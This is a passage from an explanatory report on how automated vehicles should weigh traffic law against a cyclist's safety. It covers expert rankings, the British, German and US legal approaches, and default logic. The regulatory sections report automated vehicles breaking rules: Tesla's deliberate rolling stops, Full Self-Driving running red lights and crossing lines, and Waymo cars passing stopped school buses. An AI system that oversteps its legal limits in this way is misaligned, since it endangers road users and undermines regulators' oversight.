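The twelve experts who put the cyclist first mostly cited the cyclist's lack of protection and the duty to minimise harm. One mentioned Vision Zero, the policy goal of eliminating deaths and serious injuries on the road. Nobody put the passenger first, because the car protects the passenger and arriving on time matters less morally than someone else's safety. Suryana and colleagues summarise the result as the safety of vulnerable road users first, the safety of the whole traffic system second and individual convenience last.

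The individual rankings, which can be worked out from the totals, show more division than that summary does. Nobody put the cyclist last, so the seven experts who put the passenger second must have put the cyclist first and the policymaker third. Five others ranked the cyclist first, the policymaker second and the passenger third, and another five ranked the policymaker first, the cyclist second and the passenger third.

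Only five of the seventeen experts gave the order in the summary, and the most common order put the passenger above the policymaker. The summary is still defensible if one compares two people at a time. All seventeen experts ranked the cyclist above the passenger, twelve ranked the cyclist above the policymaker, and ten ranked the policymaker above the passenger. If two of those ten had ranked the passenger above the policymaker instead, the passenger would have come second.

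None of the experts ranked the policymaker first, the passenger second and the cyclist third. A vehicle would follow that order if it put distant reasons before near ones and treated the cyclist's need for room as a tactical reason. Because the experts ranked people rather than levels of reasons, their answers can't show whether they would put normative reasons above strategic or tactical ones in other cases.

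The wording of the question also affects what the ranking can show. The cyclist's and policymaker's wishes are both about safety, while the passenger's is only about time. An expert who cared only about safety would have put the passenger last and then had to choose between the other two. An expert might have put the policymaker first out of respect for the law, or in the belief that following painted lines protects more people than giving one cyclist extra room.

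Suryana and colleagues identify three of the five experts who put the policymaker first: the legal specialist, the British safety consultant and an Israeli researcher on public perception and ethics. The consultant and the Israeli researcher regarded policymakers as legitimate representatives of the public who build safety into roads and rules. The legal specialist said that policymakers' priorities should align with protecting vulnerable people, so ranking the policymaker first indirectly favoured the cyclist. The consultant was the one who expected the vehicle to overtake because British law allowed it, so putting the policymaker first doesn't commit an expert to keeping the vehicle behind the cyclist.

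The eighteenth expert, an American researcher on technical validation and travel behaviour, declined to rank the three people. This expert argued that legal and safety obligations should determine what the vehicle does, and that trading one person's preferences against another's is inappropriate.

The refusal raises a real problem with the question. Suryana and colleagues asked about intentions because they thought participants would find the word clearer, and they treated each intention as a stand-in for a reason. That works well for the cyclist, whose wish for room has an obvious justification, but less well for the passenger, who may not have a good reason to hurry. But a list of obligations would need a ranking too. The vehicle has a legal obligation not to cross the line and, arguably, a moral one not to harass a cyclist by following closely for ten minutes, and it can't always meet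 both while moving at a reasonable speed.

### The three-part principle

From the inferred priorities and the explicit rankings, Suryana and colleagues derive a principle with three parts:

1. The vehicle must always put the safety of the most vulnerable road users, in this case the cyclist, above the interests of better-protected people such as its passengers.
2. Obeying the law is the default. The vehicle may depart from it, within careful limits, if strict obedience would endanger vulnerable people or go against collective interests, for instance by causing discomfort, confusion or indirect risks to road users and the wider public. It may do so only if safety can be fully maintained.
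3. Any departure from the law must aim at the public good and not merely at the convenience of the people in the vehicle.

Some of the experts would not accept every part. The legal specialist wanted the vehicle to follow the rules and would probably reject the permission in the second part. The seven who ranked the passenger above the policymaker might find the third part too strict. A consultant on driving strategy said that the vehicle should protect its occupants first in uncertain situations, which is hard to reconcile with the first part, but later in the interview ranked the cyclist highest. Experts' general statements may therefore be a poor guide to how they judge a particular case.

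The principle also comes from a single scene, and Suryana and colleagues say they haven't tested whether it applies to other traffic situations or to places with different norms. They haven't built it into a vehicle's planning software either. However, *CARE-Drive*, also by Suryana and colleagues, already uses a reference decision derived from expert reasoning as a benchmark for AI models.

### Choosing between the four options

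Suppose the passenger is late, the cyclist is riding calmly and no traffic is waiting behind the car. Under the principle, the vehicle stays behind the cyclist, which is lawful and endangers nobody. Only the passenger would gain from a pass, so the third part rules out crossing the line. A small-gap pass might just fit inside the lane, but it would bring the car close to the cyclist, and under the first part the vehicle may not trade the cyclist's safety for the passenger's time.

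Now suppose six cars are waiting behind the automated vehicle, the cyclist keeps glancing back nervously, and the opposite lane is clearly empty for a long way. Staying behind the cyclist now causes discomfort and perhaps some risk, since one of the waiting drivers may try to overtake everybody at once. The second part therefore permits a pass across the line if it is safe, and a large gap gives the cyclist the most room. The passenger also gets to the meeting sooner, but that played no part in the decision.

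The choice between a medium and a large gap is harder. If any crossing of the line counts as the same offence, the large gap is better for the cyclist and no worse legally. But "within careful limits" could also mean crossing no further than necessary, which would favour the medium gap. Giving priority to the cyclist's safety doesn't fully decide between them, because beyond a certain distance more room may only make the cyclist more comfortable.

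The principle is least definite about how much added risk would make a pass unsafe. Every pass adds a little risk, so "fully maintained" has to allow some if the vehicle is ever to use its permission to cross the line, and somebody has to set the limit. The experts' conditions, such as a clear opposite lane and an adequate distance from the cyclist, don't include a figure. One manufacturer could program its cars to pass one metre from the cyclist and another two metres, and both could claim to follow the principle.

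Waiting time raises a similar difficulty, because Suryana and colleagues don't say how long a queue must last before the vehicle may treat the delay as a collective interest. A queue hardly harms the public if it lasts ten seconds but probably does if it lasts ten minutes.

The third part is also easy to satisfy formally. Almost any pass that helps the passenger will also help a driver behind or relieve the cyclist, so a manufacturer whose customers dislike waiting can nearly always cite a public benefit. A stricter test would be whether the vehicle would make the same pass if it were empty. A vehicle that crosses the line only when its passenger is late would fail this test.

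Even that test gives a strange answer if the passenger is bleeding badly and needs a hospital. The vehicle would have no reason to hurry without the passenger, but survival matters much more than convenience. Suryana and colleagues don't say whether saving one occupant's life counts as serving the public good. The first part would still forbid the vehicle to endanger the cyclist. Whether it could cross the double line when the opposite lane is empty depends on how one reads "public good". The experts' rankings don't help here, because the interviewer asked them only about a passenger with a meeting.

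## Where the law sets the priority

The experts mostly treated traffic law as a default, which a vehicle may depart from if it has a good enough reason. Public authorities have to be more exact, because a court or an inspector may later have to determine whether the vehicle was allowed to cross the line. Britain has a written exception for slow cyclists, Germany refers some conflicts to a human supervisor, and the US regulator has objected when a manufacturer wrote its own exception.

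### Britain: a written exception

The *Using the road* section of the Highway Code, Britain's official guide to the rules of the road, forbids drivers to overtake if they would have to cross or straddle the double white lines between opposing lanes when the solid line is nearest to them. Rule 129, reproduced in the British driving authority's bulletin *Lines and lane markings on the road*, sets out the exceptions. A driver may cross the solid line "if necessary, provided the road is clear", to pass a stationary vehicle or to overtake a pedal cycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle travelling at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less.

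A driver behind a bicycle therefore has three things to check:

1. The bicycle is travelling at 16 km/h or less.
2. The road is clear.
3. Crossing the line is necessary.

Whether the first condition is met depends on the version of the running example. The cyclists in *CARE-Drive* (13 km/h), the Delft simulation (5 km/h) and Calvert and Mecacci's model (4 metres per second, or 14.4 km/h) are all slow enough to meet it. In the interview study, the cyclist rides at half the car's speed, so the exception applies only if the car was travelling at 32 km/h or less.

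The speed limit affects how long a car spends on the wrong side of the road when overtaking. Suppose a car passes at 40 km/h and has to gain 30 metres on a bicycle to get safely past. If the cyclist is doing 13 km/h, this takes 4 seconds and about 44 metres of road. If the cyclist is doing 25 km/h, it takes 7.2 seconds and 80 metres. An oncoming car at 40 km/h would cover the same distance in that time, so the driver would need to see about 90 metres ahead in the first case and 160 in the second. A driver who waits behind the faster cyclist also loses less time.

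"Necessary" is harder to interpret. It could mean that the driver can't overtake without crossing, or that the driver needs to overtake at all. The first reading seems better, because a driver can nearly always follow a moving bicycle, so the exception would hardly ever apply under the second. The Highway Code elsewhere advises drivers to leave cyclists at least 1.5 metres at speeds up to 30 mph. If the cyclist takes up 60 centimetres and rides half a metre from the edge of a 3.5-metre lane, a car 1.8 metres wide that leaves this gap will be 90 centimetres over the line, so crossing is necessary in the first sense.

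The large-gap pass is therefore lawful in Britain when the cyclist is riding at 13 km/h and the road is clear. The people who wrote the rule already settled the conflict between it and the cyclist's need for room, so the vehicle doesn't have to weigh a painted line against a nervous cyclist. The passenger's meeting has no bearing on whether the pass is lawful.

But the exception no longer applies if the cyclist speeds up to 17 km/h, even if the opposite lane is empty and ten cars are waiting behind. A cyclist who climbs a hill at 15 km/h may reach 20 km/h just over the top, when the car is already alongside. A manufacturer would therefore have to decide how long the cyclist must stay below the limit before the car pulls out, and how much error to allow in the speed measurement. That leaves the manufacturer some discretion, but much less than if it had to decide whether to cross the line at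 all.

Other places have different rules for the same marking. The Hong Kong Transport Department says drivers must not cross or drive on double white lines if the nearer line is solid, and lists no allowance for slow bicycles alongside that instruction. A vehicle programmed for Britain would need different software in Hong Kong, even if the cyclist, road and passenger were the same.

### Germany: stop and ask a human

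German legislators couldn't list every situation in which a driverless vehicle might have to break a rule, so they set up a procedure. The law firm Luther explains that an act in force since July 2021 permits level 4 vehicles without drivers in defined operating areas, provided that a natural person acts as technical supervisor. The supervisor must be able to intervene in an emergency but doesn't have to watch the vehicle all the time. The act added these rules to the Road Traffic Act as sections 1d to 1l.

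Section 1e, as enacted in 2021, requires equipment that enables the vehicle to obey the traffic rules that apply to drivers. If the vehicle could continue its trip only by breaking traffic law, it must put itself into a minimal-risk condition, which means stopping in as safe a place as possible with its hazard lights on. The vehicle then proposes manoeuvres to the technical supervisor and sends data about the situation so that the supervisor can decide whether to approve one.

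Under section 1f, the supervisor may approve a manoeuvre to get the trip moving again only if the data are good enough to judge the situation and the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety. The vehicle must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger anyone, the vehicle must not carry it out and must go into the minimal-risk condition instead.

Suppose a van has broken down in the lane beside a solid line. The automated vehicle stops, proposes to drive around the van and sends its camera images to a supervisor. The supervisor sees that the opposite lane is empty and approves, and the vehicle crosses the line unless it detects a danger. The vehicle leaves it to the supervisor to consider how long the van is likely to stay there, whether the passengers are stranded and what the line is for.

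A vehicle behind a bicycle can continue its trip lawfully, even if only at walking pace, so the condition in section 1e isn't met and the vehicle has no manoeuvre to propose to the supervisor. It can't pass within the lane either, because German traffic regulations require a car to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist in a town. Staying behind is the only one of the four options left. If the cyclist gets a puncture and stops in the lane, the trip is blocked and the supervisor may approve a pass.

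Section 1e sets no minimum speed. If a manufacturer argued that driving at 5 km/h for twenty minutes doesn't count as continuing the trip, it would be deciding for itself how slow is too slow, and the procedure is supposed to take that kind of decision away from it.

Stopping to ask also has drawbacks. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child Raises* (2026), a news summary, describes how driverless taxis run by Alphabet's Waymo stalled at traffic lights without power during a San Francisco blackout in December 2025. They blocked streets, and one emergency vehicle waited 40 minutes. People had to retrieve at least 63 of the taxis. These cars weren't operating under German law, but a rule that requires every vehicle in a fleet to stop when in doubt could have the same result.

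The human can also be wrong. According to the same summary, a Waymo taxi stopped behind a school bus in January 2026 and then drove on after a remote agent mistakenly confirmed that no children were present. A German supervisor would likewise depend on data from the vehicle. The vehicle's own check would catch some mistakes, but it's least useful when the vehicle requested help because it couldn't interpret the scene.

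#### Human life comes first, but only in some conflicts

Section 1e also contains an explicit ranking. The vehicle must have an accident-avoidance system designed to prevent and reduce harm. If harm to one legally protected interest or another is unavoidable, the system must consider their importance and give the highest priority to protecting human life. If the unavoidable danger is to one human life or another, the system may not weigh the lives by personal characteristics such as age.

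This priority is strict, but it applies only to unavoidable harm, so it settles the crash dilemmas but not the cyclist case. As worded, it also doesn't give vehicles general permission to break traffic rules to save a life. If a passenger is bleeding badly, the ranking doesn't require the vehicle to cross the line, because the passenger's injury isn't one of the harms the accident-avoidance system is choosing between.

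Requiring the supervisor to be a natural person fits the tracing condition of meaningful human control, because investigators know who approved a manoeuvre. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the German digital industry association, calls for the law to let companies serve as supervisors too. Bitkom argues that an organisation with clearly assigned roles could divide the work more practically and handle larger fleets. That argument is reasonable if thousands of vehicles need supervision, but responsibility would be harder to trace if one employee reads the data, another approves the manoeuvre and a third wrote the instructions both follow.

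### The United States: the rolling-stop recall

In October 2020, Tesla sent a software update to drivers testing Full Self-Driving Beta, its level 2 system. The update introduced a "rolling stop", which let the car drive without stopping through an all-way stop, a junction where every road has a stop sign. Drivers in the United States must stop completely at these signs, though many just slow down.

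Tesla described the function in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the form that it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The car rolled through at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h), and only if it met seven conditions:

1. The driver had enabled the function in the settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
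4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction.
6. Visibility was sufficient as it approached.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

Tesla met the regulator on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the function, and decided on 20 January to recall the 53,822 vehicles that had it. The recall report describes the decision as voluntary. The remedy was another software update, sent over the air from early February, that disabled the function. The stated reason was that entering such a junction without a complete stop may increase the risk of collision. Tesla knew of no collisions, injuries or deaths related to the function, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, said on Twitter that "there were no safety issues", as Insurance Journal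 (2022) reported.

Musk's claim has some merit. The conditions are more detailed than those in the British rule on cyclists, and the car was moving at little more than a jogging pace. However, the absence of known collisions is weaker evidence than it looks, because the function began with a limited group of early testers. The conditions also depended on what the car detected. A full stop is most useful when the car has failed to detect a pedestrian, because it gives the car and its driver more time to look. A car that rolls through at 5.6 mph covers 2.5 metres every second.

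Tesla's conditions also don't include any reason for rolling through, whereas the British exception at least requires the crossing to be necessary. Tesla's list sets out when the breach would be safe enough, and the car then rolls through because the driver chose that setting. The driver may have wanted a smoother ride or to save a few seconds. Suryana and colleagues derived from their interviews the principle that any departure from the law has to serve the public good, and neither reason would meet it.

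The recall report gives collision risk as the ground, not illegality itself, so it doesn't establish that every breach of a traffic rule is a safety defect. No court ruled on the question, because Tesla withdrew the function first. Still, the recall is a warning to any manufacturer that wants to write a similar exception for cyclists, such as letting its cars cross a double yellow line to pass a slow cyclist when the opposite lane is clear. That wording would be almost the same as the British rule, but in a state without such an exception, the car would be breaking the law because its manufacturer had programmed it to, and it would risk a head-on collision.

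### From one function to traffic violations in general

The regulator's later cases cover many more kinds of violation. In October 2025 the regulator opened an investigation, numbered PE25012, into an estimated 2,882,566 Teslas equipped with Full Self-Driving. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) cites 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. Most concern cars that went through red lights or entered opposing lanes. Some drivers complained that cars crossed double yellow lines while going straight, which is part of what the vehicle behind the cyclist would have to do.

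These cases differ from the rolling stop because nobody has shown that Tesla intended them. A car might cross a double yellow line because its software misread the marking, or because it recognised the marking but gave another reason more weight. A better camera or better recognition software might fix the first fault but not the second. In at least some of the red-light crashes, the car seems to have stopped completely before entering the junction. That suggests it had detected some reason to stop, but doesn't show why it moved off again.

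Because the system is level 2, the regulator holds the driver fully responsible for obeying traffic law. It is therefore investigating whether the car's unexpected manoeuvres leave the driver enough warning and time to intervene. A driver can't put the traffic rule first if they notice only after the car has entered the other lane.

Two months later, NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), defined the alleged defect to include responses to signals, signs or lane markings that "may constitute a traffic violation", inadequate warnings to the driver, and violations at railway crossings. By then the regulator had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports filed under a standing order and 4 media reports. In September 2026, the Chinese news site Sina (新浪网) reported in *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) that the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation,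 and that no recall had been ordered.

Driverless taxis have no driver to correct them, so the regulator looks at the software and the company that runs it. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its taxis because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo describes the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), and in the same passage mentions features that keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles. Two sensible aims, getting out of the way and waiting for children, may have conflicted.

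Waymo said it had finished updating the software on 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026 the regulator opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 of its vehicles, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). A recall query examines whether a remedy worked. The regulator says most of the incidents it identified happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Both statements can be true, and the query hasn't yet produced a finding.

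On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. One was for cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other was for junctions where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, 2026). Waymo had already updated the software for the second problem but was still working on a remedy for the first. California had barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into active construction zones.

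The regulator is also considering whether to investigate Tesla's own driverless taxis. In October 2026, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), it began reviewing a petition alleging that they speed in active school zones. It must decide by about 21 January 2027, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* (2026).

### Which reasons the vehicle may consider

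The reasons available to the software differ across the three legal solutions. The last column assumes a cyclist riding at 13 km/h, a clear opposite lane and, for the United States, a state with no exception for passing bicycles.

| Legal solution | What the vehicle may consider | What it may not decide for itself | Result behind the cyclist |
|---|---|---|---|
| British written exception | The cyclist's speed, whether the road is clear, whether it must cross to pass | Whether some other benefit justifies crossing | May pass with a large gap |
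| German referral | Traffic rules, danger to people, whether the trip can lawfully continue | Whether a blocked trip justifies breaking a rule | Stays behind, with no referral |
| US rolling-stop recall, extended to the line | Traffic rules and safety within them | Whether a breach is safe enough to be worth making | Stays behind |

Under all three solutions, the passenger's hurry can still affect the route, or how soon the car makes a pass that is already lawful, but it cannot justify breaking the law.

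### For and against strict compliance

The most practical argument for obeying the line is that it makes the vehicle predictable. According to the Hong Kong guidance, authorities use double white lines where drivers have a limited view of the road. A driver coming round the bend relies on traffic in the other lane to stay there. The vehicle behind the cyclist may detect no oncoming traffic only because the bend hides that driver. The line therefore gives the vehicle information about the road that its sensors may lack.

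School buses are a clearer example. A child may step out from in front of the bus, where an approaching car can't see them, so drivers have to wait even when the road looks empty. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a Waymo taxi stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. A rule that let cars pass whenever they detected no children would fail when the bus hid a child from view, which is when stopping matters most.

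Supporters of strict compliance also argue that traffic rules have democratic authority because legislators answer to voters. A manufacturer answers mainly to its customers, who are usually the car's occupants. An inspector can also check whether a car crossed a line far more easily than whether it gave the right weight to the reasons for crossing.

A rule written for ordinary traffic can make an unusual situation more dangerous. If an automated vehicle stays behind a cyclist rather than cross double white lines, an impatient driver may overtake them both, so that one vehicle's strict compliance leads to a worse breach by another. Traffic flow matters too. In *Can you overtake cyclists on double white lines?* (Ross, 2023), a British advice column, a motorist complained that long queues build up behind cyclists and that some drivers cross the lines anyway. He asked whether the police would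 "use some common sense" if he did the same on a clear road. This is only one motorist's account, but the kind of road he describes is familiar.

His question also shows why common practice is a poor guide for software. A human driver who crosses the line to pass a cyclist on an empty road can hope that an officer will judge that particular case leniently afterwards. A manufacturer would be asking for leniency in advance, for every car and every road. Common practice does matter somewhat for predictability, since other drivers may not expect a car to behave more strictly than everyone else. But that is a better reason to make the car's next move obvious, for instance by braking early and gently, than to copy the offence.

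Where a situation is foreseeable, the arguments for deviation support changing the law more than letting manufacturers break it. Slow cyclists on narrow roads are easy to foresee, and the British rule shows that legislators can write an exception for them in one sentence. Legislators can't foresee every blocked lane or failed traffic light, so the case for referring those situations to a human is stronger. Neither approach deals with a cyclist riding at 17 km/h with a queue behind, because the British exception doesn't cover that speed and the situation would never trigger the German procedure. Legislators could raise the exception's speed limit or add the queue as a further condition, but a programmer would still have to turn words like "clear" and "necessary" into tests that a computer can run.

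## Rules with exceptions: logics of outweighing and excluding reasons

A programmer who encodes the British exception for slow cyclists has to decide whether the ban on crossing the line still counts as a reason against overtaking, but is outweighed by stronger reasons, or stops counting when the exception applies. The car overtakes in both versions, but they can give different results when something else changes, such as a lorry appearing in the opposite lane. Philosophers have debated this distinction for fifty years, and logicians have formalised it precisely enough to program.

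### Raz: reasons not to act on a reason

Joseph Raz introduced exclusionary reasons in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975). Moore, in *Requiem for a Concept*, recalls that Raz called them the book's "central new idea concerning practical reason". An ordinary, or first-order, reason counts for or against an act. An exclusionary reason is a second-order reason not to act on certain first-order reasons. It adds no weight to either side, but it always prevails over the reasons it covers, however strong they are, because it excludes them from the weighing.

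In Raz's example, Colin is deciding whether to send his son to a private school. The school offers a good education, but it is expensive and his choice would undermine state schools. Colin has promised to consider only his son's interests. The promise bars him from acting on the expense or the effect on state schools, though both matter as much as before. He should therefore choose the private school, even if those two considerations would otherwise have outweighed the reasons for it.

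Raz thought that legal rules work in a similar way. *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (Heuer, 2023) explains Raz's notion of a protected reason, which combines a first-order reason with an exclusionary one. *On the Exclusionary Scope of Razian Reasons* (Moreso, 2024) applies this to law, where a norm gives people a reason to do what it prescribes and a reason not to act on considerations against doing so. On this view, the double line is a reason for the vehicle to stay behind the cyclist, and it also bars the vehicle from overtaking because of the passenger's meeting. In a weighted sum, an important enough meeting would outweigh the reason to stay behind, but if the line excludes the meeting, the meeting's importance makes no difference.

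A protected reason can still lose to reasons it does not exclude. Heuer gives the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch when an elderly relative urgently needs help. The need can defeat the promise, even if helping the relative isn't itself an obligation. A double line might likewise exclude the passenger's convenience without excluding a threat to somebody's life. Suryana and colleagues' principle similarly excludes the passenger's convenience but not the cyclist's discomfort. Moreso has doubts about how much legal norms exclude, but a manufacturer would need to decide how much the line excludes. If it excludes every reason for crossing, the vehicle stays behind the cyclist even when the cyclist is nervous and six cars are waiting.

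A common objection is that exclusion is nothing new, because an excluded reason is simply one with a weight of zero. In his lecture slides *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, John Horty quotes Stephen Perry for this view and finds similar ones in Jonathan Dancy and Mark Schroeder. Horty himself once built a formal theory that excluded a reason if its priority fell below a threshold.

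He now replies with an example. A captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders the soldier not to, and a colonel tells the soldier to ignore the major. The soldier should obey the captain. If the colonel had pushed the major's order below the threshold for what counts, the captain's lower-ranking order would have fallen below it too, leaving the soldier with no order to follow. Horty accepts that exclusion sometimes spreads downwards. If a reliable mathematician warns that a colleague is too unreliable to trust, the warning also discredits anyone less reliable than that colleague.

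The story works well against the threshold theory, but it is less effective against someone who sets only the major's weight to zero and leaves the captain's alone, because that gives the right result. *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* (Himma, 2024) argues more generally that deliberation never needs exclusionary reasons. Even if Himma is right about people, the distinction between giving a reason zero weight and excluding it is useful in software. Further training could raise a learned weight from zero to 0.02, but it couldn't make the overtaking software use a calendar it never receives.

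### Horty: reasons as default rules

*Reasons as Defaults* (Horty, 2012) gives a precise account of how reasons interact. It uses default logic, in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird may conclude that Tweety flies, but should withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. "Birds fly" is a default, a rule that holds unless something interferes. "Penguins don't fly" is another default, with a higher priority.

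To work out what follows, Horty considers possible sets of accepted defaults, which he calls scenarios. For any scenario, he defines four terms:

- A default is *triggered* if its premise follows from the facts and the conclusions of the accepted defaults. Its premise then counts as a reason.
- A default is *conflicted* if the facts and the accepted conclusions already imply the opposite of its conclusion.
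- A default is *defeated* if a triggered default with a higher priority supports a contrary conclusion.
- A default is *binding* if it is triggered and is neither conflicted nor defeated.

A scenario is stable if it contains exactly the defaults that are binding in it. Horty adds a condition to stop defaults from supporting themselves, as in "the road is clear, so the road is clear". The stable scenarios that meet this condition determine what the reasoner should conclude.

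### The cyclist case in Horty's system

The example is simplest if the only pass available would cross the double line, so that "do not cross" and "do not overtake" mean the same thing. The vehicle has three defaults:

- *Line*: there is a double line, so do not overtake.
- *Pass*: the cyclist is slow and the opposite lane is clear, so overtake.
- *Gap*: there is too little side clearance, so do not overtake.

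Suppose *Gap* has the highest priority, followed by *Line* and then *Pass*. The cyclist is slow, the opposite lane is clear and there is plenty of room. *Line* and *Pass* are triggered, but *Gap* isn't, so its priority makes no difference. *Line* defeats *Pass* because it ranks higher and supports the contrary conclusion. The scenario containing only *Line* is stable, and the vehicle stays behind the cyclist.

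If the designer swaps *Line* and *Pass*, the same facts trigger the same defaults, but *Pass* now defeats *Line*. The vehicle overtakes.

Suppose that bollards on the far side of the road leave too little clearance for the cyclist. *Gap* is triggered and defeats *Pass*, so the vehicle stays behind under both orders, but the explanations differ. Both *Line* and *Gap* are binding if *Line* ranks above *Pass*, but only *Gap* is binding if *Pass* ranks above *Line*, because on Horty's definition *Pass* still defeats *Line* even though *Gap* defeats *Pass*. In that second case, a log of binding defaults would list clearance as the only reason for staying behind, and an inspector might wonder whether the vehicle had detected the line.

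If the designer doesn't rank *Line* against *Pass* and there is plenty of room, there are two stable scenarios, one for each. Horty discusses choosing one arbitrarily, treating both conclusions as things the vehicle ought to do, or accepting only what all the scenarios have in common. The last policy is the most cautious, and here it gives no instruction, so the car will presumably keep following the cyclist. Leaving out the ranking therefore favours *Line* in practice.

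### How exclusion differs from defeat

Horty represents exclusion using defaults whose conclusion is that another default is "out". A default that is out can't be triggered, so it can't defeat other defaults either.

Suppose road workers have put up a temporary sign telling drivers to disregard the double line. The designer adds a default called *Sign*, which excludes *Line* when such a sign is present. *Pass* is now binding, and the vehicle overtakes even if *Line* has the higher priority. The sign hasn't changed the ranking or given the vehicle a stronger reason to overtake.

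With *Pass* ranked above *Line*, the vehicle would have overtaken even without the sign. Defeat and exclusion produce different results when a lorry appears in the opposite lane, so that *Pass* is no longer triggered. If *Pass* had only defeated *Line*, *Line* becomes binding again and the vehicle stays behind. If *Line* has been excluded, no default applies, and the logic doesn't require the vehicle to keep out of the lorry's way.

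| Situation | *Line* above *Pass* | *Pass* above *Line* |
|---|---|---|
| Enough room, clear lane | Stay behind | Overtake |
| Too little room, clear lane | Stay behind | Stay behind |
| Enough room, lorry in the lane | Stay behind | Stay behind |
| Enough room, clear lane, sign cancels the line | Overtake | Overtake |
| Enough room, lorry in the lane, sign cancels the line | No verdict | No verdict |

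A programmer who cancels a rule therefore has to check what else the rule was preventing. Here, the vehicle needs a separate default against entering an occupied lane. Exclusions can also be cancelled. In one of Horty's examples, a person who has taken a drug that makes everything look red should disregard how things look, but an antidote makes how things look a good reason again. Similarly, if the dates on the temporary sign have passed, another default can exclude *Sign*, so that *Line* applies again.

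John Pollock's work contains an objection to letting a weak default exclude a strong one, as Horty's system does. Pollock held that a belief unjustified by one standard must also be unjustified by any stricter standard. But if a weak reason can exclude a strong one, a stricter standard that disregards the weak reason restores the strong one, so raising the standard can make a belief justified. Horty replies that this can happen, and gives the example of a jailhouse informer under different legal standards of evidence. A lax court might let the informer's word discredit a good witness, while a strict court would refuse to hear the informer and so believe the witness.

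That reply is more convincing for evidence than for orders. If an impatient passenger could exclude *Line* by pressing a button, giving the button a low priority wouldn't stop it from working, because exclusion doesn't depend on priority. Horty tentatively suggests protecting a default by adding to its conclusion that the default is not excluded. *Line* would then support both staying behind and its own continued force.

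Horty presents the protected default as the winner, but the definitions above also allow a stable scenario in which the vehicle accepts the button's default. *Line* is excluded in that scenario, so it can't be triggered or defeat the button's default. A manufacturer would do better to forbid weaker defaults from excluding stronger ones wherever the ranking reflects authority.

### Dancy: reasons that change sides

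Raz's and Horty's accounts both require us to know what a reason supports before we can exclude or rank it. Dancy argues that what a reason supports depends on context, a view called holism about reasons. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue.

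The cyclist's speed can likewise count for or against overtaking. A cyclist who slows down on a hill gives the vehicle a reason to overtake, but one who slows down to turn across the road gives it a reason to stay behind, because a passing car would hit them.

One objection is that "the cyclist is slow" is only part of the reason to overtake. The full reason is that the cyclist is slow and isn't about to turn, and that always counts in favour. Dancy replies that a reason is different from the conditions that enable it to count. The fact that the cyclist isn't turning allows the slow speed to favour overtaking, but doesn't favour it by itself. This seems right as a description of how drivers think, since nobody overtakes a cyclist *because* the cyclist is going straight on.

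Dancy argues from holism to an extreme form of particularism, on which morality doesn't rest on general principles at all. If he is right, no manufacturer could write a complete list of defaults. *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), the paper that preceded Horty's book, uses default logic to examine the step from holism to particularism. A designer can add a default that excludes *Pass* when the cyclist signals a turn, and another under which a slowing cyclist who signals is a reason to stay behind. The slow speed then counts towards staying behind instead of passing, even though every default is general, so holism alone doesn't establish particularism. Dancy's argument still describes a difficulty for engineers, who have to anticipate both the arm signal and the cyclist who turns without signalling.

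### Queensland's overtaking rules in code

*Validation of Autonomous Vehicle Overtaking under Queensland Road Rules*, by Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues, applies a related logic, defeasible deontic logic, to real overtaking rules. This logic represents duties that can have exceptions, and it marks an act as obligatory [O], forbidden [F] or permitted [P]. Forbidding an act is the same as making it obligatory not to do it, and an act is permitted if there is no obligation not to do it.

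Rule 140 in Queensland forbids a driver to overtake a vehicle unless the driver has a clear view of approaching traffic and can overtake safely. With shortened names, Bhuiyan and colleagues encode it like this:

```
r140:     => [F] overtake
r140exc:  clear_view & can_safely_overtake => [P] overtake
r140exc >> r140
```

The first line has no conditions, so overtaking is forbidden by default. The second permits it if both conditions hold, and the third gives this exception priority over the ban. Without the third line, the program would reach no conclusion when the conditions held, because this logic needs a ranking to resolve conflicts between rules. In Horty's terms, the exception defeats the ban without excluding it. If the driver loses the clear view, the ban applies again.

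Queensland law counts a bicycle as a vehicle, so rule 140 also covers overtaking a cyclist. Rule 144A, much like *Gap*, requires a safe lateral distance when passing a cyclist.

The logic can't determine whether a view is clear or an overtake is safe. Bhuiyan and colleagues therefore wrote 694 database queries by hand, which use data such as speeds, positions and lane markings to decide whether each condition is true. For a vague term such as "safe distance", they calculate a figure using methods from traffic research. The reasoning program Turnip then applies the encoded rules to the conditions that hold.

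The system repeats this check for every twentieth of a second of a simulated drive. One overtake lasted 11.1 seconds and so required 222 checks. At 5.9 seconds the vehicle failed to keep a safe distance from an approaching vehicle, and the system classified the whole manoeuvre as illegal because of that one failure.

#### Forty overtakes and thirty-two drivers

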